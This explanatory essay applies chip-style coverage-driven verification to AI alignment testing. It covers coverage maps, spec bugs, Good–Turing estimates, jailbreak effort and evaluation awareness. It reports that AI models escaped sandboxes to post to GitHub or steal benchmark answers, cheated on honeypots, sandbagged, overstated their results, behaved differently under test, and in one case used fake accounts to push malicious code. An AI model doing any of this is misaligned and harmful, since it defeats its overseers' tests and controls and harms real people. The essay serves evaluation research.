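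Hollander contrasts spec bugs with implementation bugs, where the specification covers the situation but the system gets it wrong. A medical AI that misses a rare disease because its training left that disease out has an implementation bug. In Hollander's experience, spec bugs cause far more project failures and deaths. They are obvious once found, but nobody can list them all in advance.

Adding conditions to a sweep may not reveal a spec bug. If the robot's engineers had tested it standing at a crossing, it would have passed unless someone had also written a check for blocked pedestrians. A chip designer who sweeps the corners already knows that the signal must peak within 15 nanoseconds, whereas an evaluator of an AI agent may lack both the condition to test and the limit to check.

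### Coverage-driven verification

Hollander helped invent coverage-driven verification, which became the standard way to check the logic of chips. Suppose a chip holds incoming data in a queue. The queue can be empty, partly full, nearly full or full, and in each clock cycle the chip can write to it, read from it or do both. This gives 12 combinations of queue state and operation, called buckets. One program generates random tests, another checks that the chip loses no data, and a third counts how often the tests reach each bucket. If the chip almost never reads and writes at once while the queue is full, the engineers change the generator to fill the queue more often.

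In 2026, Hollander proposed using the same method to find out whether AI models behave as their developers intend. The map might have six dimensions: the type of temptation, what the model knows, complicating factors, the agent's role, the severity of the possible harm and the principle at stake. If each had five values, there would be 15,625 combinations of all six dimensions but only 375 pairs of values. Hollander would start with pairs, or even single values, and choose everything else at random. Each random scenario contains 15 of the 375 pairs, so 2,500 scenarios would include each pair about 100 times.

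Pairwise testing, as in the plan for the shop's agent, may run each pair only once. A coverage map needs enough runs to estimate a failure rate for each bucket. Hollander gives these invented results as an illustration:

| Temptation | Agent's role | Runs, as a share of the target | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | Assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
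| Reputation | Researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

The first bucket has the lowest failure rate but also the fewest runs. If the target were 1,000 runs, it would have about one failure in 230 runs, and the 95% interval for its failure rate would extend to about 2.4%, so its true failure rate could be higher than the second bucket's.

Engineers revise the map as they learn more. Suppose one test run turns up an AI chief executive that secretly agrees prices with a competitor. Hollander would vary the details of that run to see how many variants fail the same way. If many do, the failure covers an area of the map and is not a fluke. If the map already has a bucket for it, the model needs more training there. If it doesn't, the engineers have found a spec bug and need new buckets, tests and checks. After retraining, they test the model on fresh random scenarios from the same area, so they don't judge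 the fix by the examples used to make it.

One commenter objected that such a map adds little if developers rely on giving a model good character, since experience alone does not make chief executives more ethical. Hollander replied that developers would still need to find out where the character training had worked. A general instruction to be good also specifies fewer situations than a detailed set of rules, so testers have more of them to discover.

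Hollander argues this by analogy, without results from a language model. But an incident OpenAI reported in July 2026 shows how a map could help. OpenAI had told an internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the isolated environment that contained it) and made the submission.

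OpenAI's published rules for its models already covered such conflicts, so this was not a spec bug. Hollander counted the prompts in OpenAI's public test set for those rules. The general clause about whose instructions take priority had 47 prompts. The clause about users who implicitly give authority to a tool's output and the clauses about confirming before an irreversible action had none. OpenAI says it tests agents with internal evaluations, so it may have tested these clauses there. The count still shows that testers can find some gaps by comparing the written rules with the tests.

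### A list with no end

According to Hollander, the hardest problem is that the list of dimensions may be endless. Long scenarios alone are manageable, because random sampling does not have to cover every possible sequence of events. But an agent that runs a company could enter almost any business, each with its own laws, rivals and temptations. Hollander suggests making a separate map for each type of business, organising the map by type of harm, or sampling types of business at random. The first option might be too much work, and none of the three produces a complete list.

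Evaluators don't need a complete list if they keep adding to it after release. Hollander recommends monitoring which buckets real use falls into and how often, then testing and training the model accordingly. If real use differs greatly from what the developers expected, they may have to withdraw the system.

Usage logs can also help evaluators estimate how much the map is missing. If n random requests include n₁ kinds of request that appear exactly once, the chance that the next request is of a kind not yet seen is about

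n₁/n.

This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 10,000 of the shop's requests include 30 kinds that appear only once, about 0.3% of new requests will be of a kind not seen before. At 100,000 requests a month, that is about 300 such requests a month.

The estimate depends on someone recognising a new kind of request when it appears. An engineer reading the delivery robot's logs might have filed its stop at the crossing under "stationary", which looked like the safest category. Complaints and accident reports can reveal distinctions that the log categories lack, and Hollander suggests looking for ideas in public records of accidents, antitrust cases and company scandals.

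Anthropic's search for its four incidents shows how the same blind spot can affect a search of the logs. Staff first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which they believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. The fourth was in another set of transcripts, where Claude turned out to have had access too. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for direct signs of access, such as public internet addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. This search was less likely to repeat the original mistake because it did not rely on a list of which tests had internet access.

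When evaluators sample live use, real users also meet a new condition before the evaluators do. OpenAI reduces this problem with the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Researchers take conversations from a recent deployment, remove identifying details and replay them with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a post about the work, reports that the method has already revealed blind spots in ordinary tests. The method cannot reveal uses that begin only after the new model comes out, perhaps because the old model was not capable enough for them.

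Chip designers face a milder version of this problem when they allow for ageing. Years of voltage and heat raise a transistor's threshold voltage, which slows the chip. The size of the increase depends on how the owner uses the product, which the designer has to guess.

Suppose the shift grows with the fifth root of operating time and reaches 25 millivolts after 8,000 hours, which is about 15 years of ordinary driving for a chip in a car. If a taxi company runs the same car 16 hours a day, the chip operates for 87,600 hours in 15 years, and the shift is

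25 × (87,600/8,000)^(1/5) ≈ 40 millivolts.

The designer guessed the hours wrong but knew that they mattered, and could have added margin to cover the taxi. An evaluator who has left out a dimension can't do the same, because they don't know where margin is needed.

### When someone looks for the worst case

A failure rate describes users who are not trying to cause a failure. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, rewording raised one request's estimated success rate from one in a million to 19%. Someone who sends the original wording ten times has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Someone who finds the worst rewording and sends it ten times has a chance of

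1 − 0.81^10 ≈ 88%.

A random sample with no failures gives little assurance against such a search. If 1,000 randomly chosen wordings all fail to break a model's safety rules, then by the rule of three, up to about 0.3% of wordings could still succeed. At that rate, an attacker drawing from the same source would need about 333 attempts on average, which takes less than six minutes at one per second. Real attackers can do better by learning from each attempt, and they can share whatever works.

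Hollander describes this as the difference between safety and security. A self-driving car is safe if it does not cause accidents, and secure if nobody can hack it. Coverage-driven testing suits safety, because accidents arise from conditions that occur with some frequency. It helps less with security, because an attacker can choose the worst case every time, however rare it would be by chance.

Chip makers have the same problem. An attacker who holds a smart card can briefly cut its supply voltage to make the processor skip a security check. Even if the designer has tested every corner of the specified voltage range, the attacker can go outside it.

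For attacks, evaluators can report the effort needed to find a failure. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports how long expert testers took to find a universal jailbreak, which is a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase, but the testers still found some way past every system's protections. This measure depends on the testers' skill and tools, and other people may be able to copy a jailbreak in seconds even if it took hours to find. A worst-case report would need to give the effort separately from the failure rate for ordinary users.

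Hollander thinks alignment, the task of making an AI system do what its developers intend, can resemble either safety or security. It is more like safety when developers are training a mostly well-behaved model to stay that way in unusual situations, and a coverage map should help with that. Defending against a capable model that is already working against its developers is more like security, because the model may look for weaknesses in the tests.

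Another incident that OpenAI reported in July 2026 shows what such weaknesses can look like. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the benchmark's answers. Hollander draws a lesson about containment as well as alignment, since an evaluator who relies only on better sampling assumes that the test environment will contain the model.

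### Models that recognise tests

The fourth premise is that the system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. A measuring probe can slow a circuit slightly by adding electrical load, but an engineer can calculate and correct for this effect.

Unlike transistors, some products detect when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Repeating the official test would have given the same misleading result. Measurements on the road exposed the difference.

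A language model can recognise a test without being programmed to. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported signs of evaluation awareness in 1% to 2% of cases for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

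The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December. It tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure.

A model that often considers whether it is being tested may still be unable to tell tests from real use. Suppose a model sees equal numbers of tests and real tasks, and suspects a test in 96% of the tests. Its suspicions are right only 52% of the time if it also suspects a test in 90% of the real tasks, but 95% of the time if it does so in 5% of them. Interpreting AISI's figure therefore requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in real use.

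Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested during real use. A commenter on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release* says that evaluation awareness was lower in simulated deployment than in real deployment when the researchers did not simulate the tools. The commenter attributes models' suspicion in both settings to tool errors and unexpected changes to files.

A model can also recognise a test and behave the same anyway, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic's written principles for Claude encourage it to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic's published figure of 43% for Mythos 5.2 seems to measure something closer to a lack of invariance. A transcript counted only if readings from inside the model connected its awareness to a concrete choice. The same measure gave 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema finds Anthropic's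 wording confusing, and the percentages do not measure whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

Researchers can test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by raising or lowering its awareness of being evaluated. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced that behaviour. OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

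*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Some runs had one extra line at the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it.

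The result is tentative, since it comes from one honeypot and a few days' work. But other tests in the same post suggest that low cheating scores can be misleading. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. It also seemed to lie, overstate its results and exploit weak marking about as often as Opus 5.5.

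Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared safety tests with similar situations in real use, where agents on long tasks came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models handled these situations worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

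These findings may be compatible. The line peralice added announced a test and also hinted at its purpose by mentioning "agent behaviour", and Fable 5.2 may have responded to the hint. The agents Hsu and Arnesen tested may also have already suspected a test, in which case telling them would have added little. Seeing no effect from announcing a test is therefore weak evidence of invariance.

### Why more samples do not remove the bias

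A simple model shows how recognition distorts a failure rate. Suppose a system fails at rate r when it recognises a test, or thinks it does, and at rate u when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share t of test runs and a share d of real tasks, then

measured rate = t × r + (1 − t) × u

real rate = d × r + (1 − d) × u.

Take the two cheating rates from peralice's experiment, so that r is 7% and u is 34%, and assume that the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of real tasks. The measured rate is 8.1% and the real rate is 31.3%. More test runs give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity:

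| Test runs | Average estimate | Standard error | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.1% | 0.9 points | 31.3% |
| 10,000 | 8.1% | 0.3 points | 31.3% |
| 100,000 | 8.1% | 0.1 points | 31.3% |

Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it estimates the failure rate only for the tested model in the tested setting. Adding more wordings and temperatures doesn't help either if every combination looks like a test to the model.

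Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the size of the bias:

real rate − measured rate = (t − d) × (u − r).

The bias disappears if either bracket is zero. Evaluators can therefore try to make tests and real use look equally test-like, or developers can try to make the model behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. If the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, u − r is negative and the test overstates the failure rate, as in the study by Hsu and Arnesen. Their results also show that two brackets are not enough, because what a model thinks a test is for can matter more than whether it suspects one.

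### Realistic and randomised tests

Hollander suggests randomising details that could give a test away, such as the computer's configuration and the timing of prompts. This helps if real use varies in the same way. If every test still has an implausible company name or a convenient file of passwords, randomising other details will not hide these cues. Replaying real conversations removes many artificial cues, although an agent's tools may still need simulating.

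A test that isn't perfectly realistic can still be useful if it leaves the model unsure whether it is being tested. A model that behaves well whenever a test seems possible will also behave well in real use, as long as it can never rule a test out. The remaining danger is a cue that occurs only in real use and that evaluators can't reproduce. Hollander expects an arms race, since more capable models will notice subtler cues.

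Randomising the setting helps less against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model might sandbag in use as well as in tests, so keeping it unsure whether it is being tested would not remove its reason to do so. Hollander suggests testing ability and safety across the same map, because an unexplained drop in ability in some buckets could reveal sandbagging.

Evaluators can also vary the model's belief about whether it is being tested, using two settings as they would a low and a high voltage. They would run the same tasks once with cues that suggest a test and once with as few of those cues as possible, then report both failure rates. To check whether the second setting works, they could give the model a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and ask it to tell them apart. If the model was trying, a score near 50% would mean that it could not.

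If a model is already hiding its behaviour, none of these methods is certain to work. Hollander hopes that developers can catch the problem earlier, because a model would probably learn to deceive in stages. They could save copies of the model throughout training, test the old copies on new scenarios, and look for a growing gap between how the model behaves in recognisable tests and in realistic ones.

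Developers can also directly measure behaviour in use. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen are starting to track the gap between behaviour in tests and behaviour in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring doesn't require imitating real use, but it finds only the failures that the monitor can detect, and some of those will already have done harm.

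### When a model mistakes real use for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

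*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation for AISI. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief that nobody real was involved therefore cannot fully explain its behaviour. Other companies' models gave similar results.

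Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even in runs where the model suspects a simulation. Discarding those runs would have removed many of the attacks. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only in tests would give the same result as one that behaves well everywhere.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have been more aware that they were being tested. Either would improve the test scores, but only better training would be expected to improve behaviour when the model believes its actions are real.
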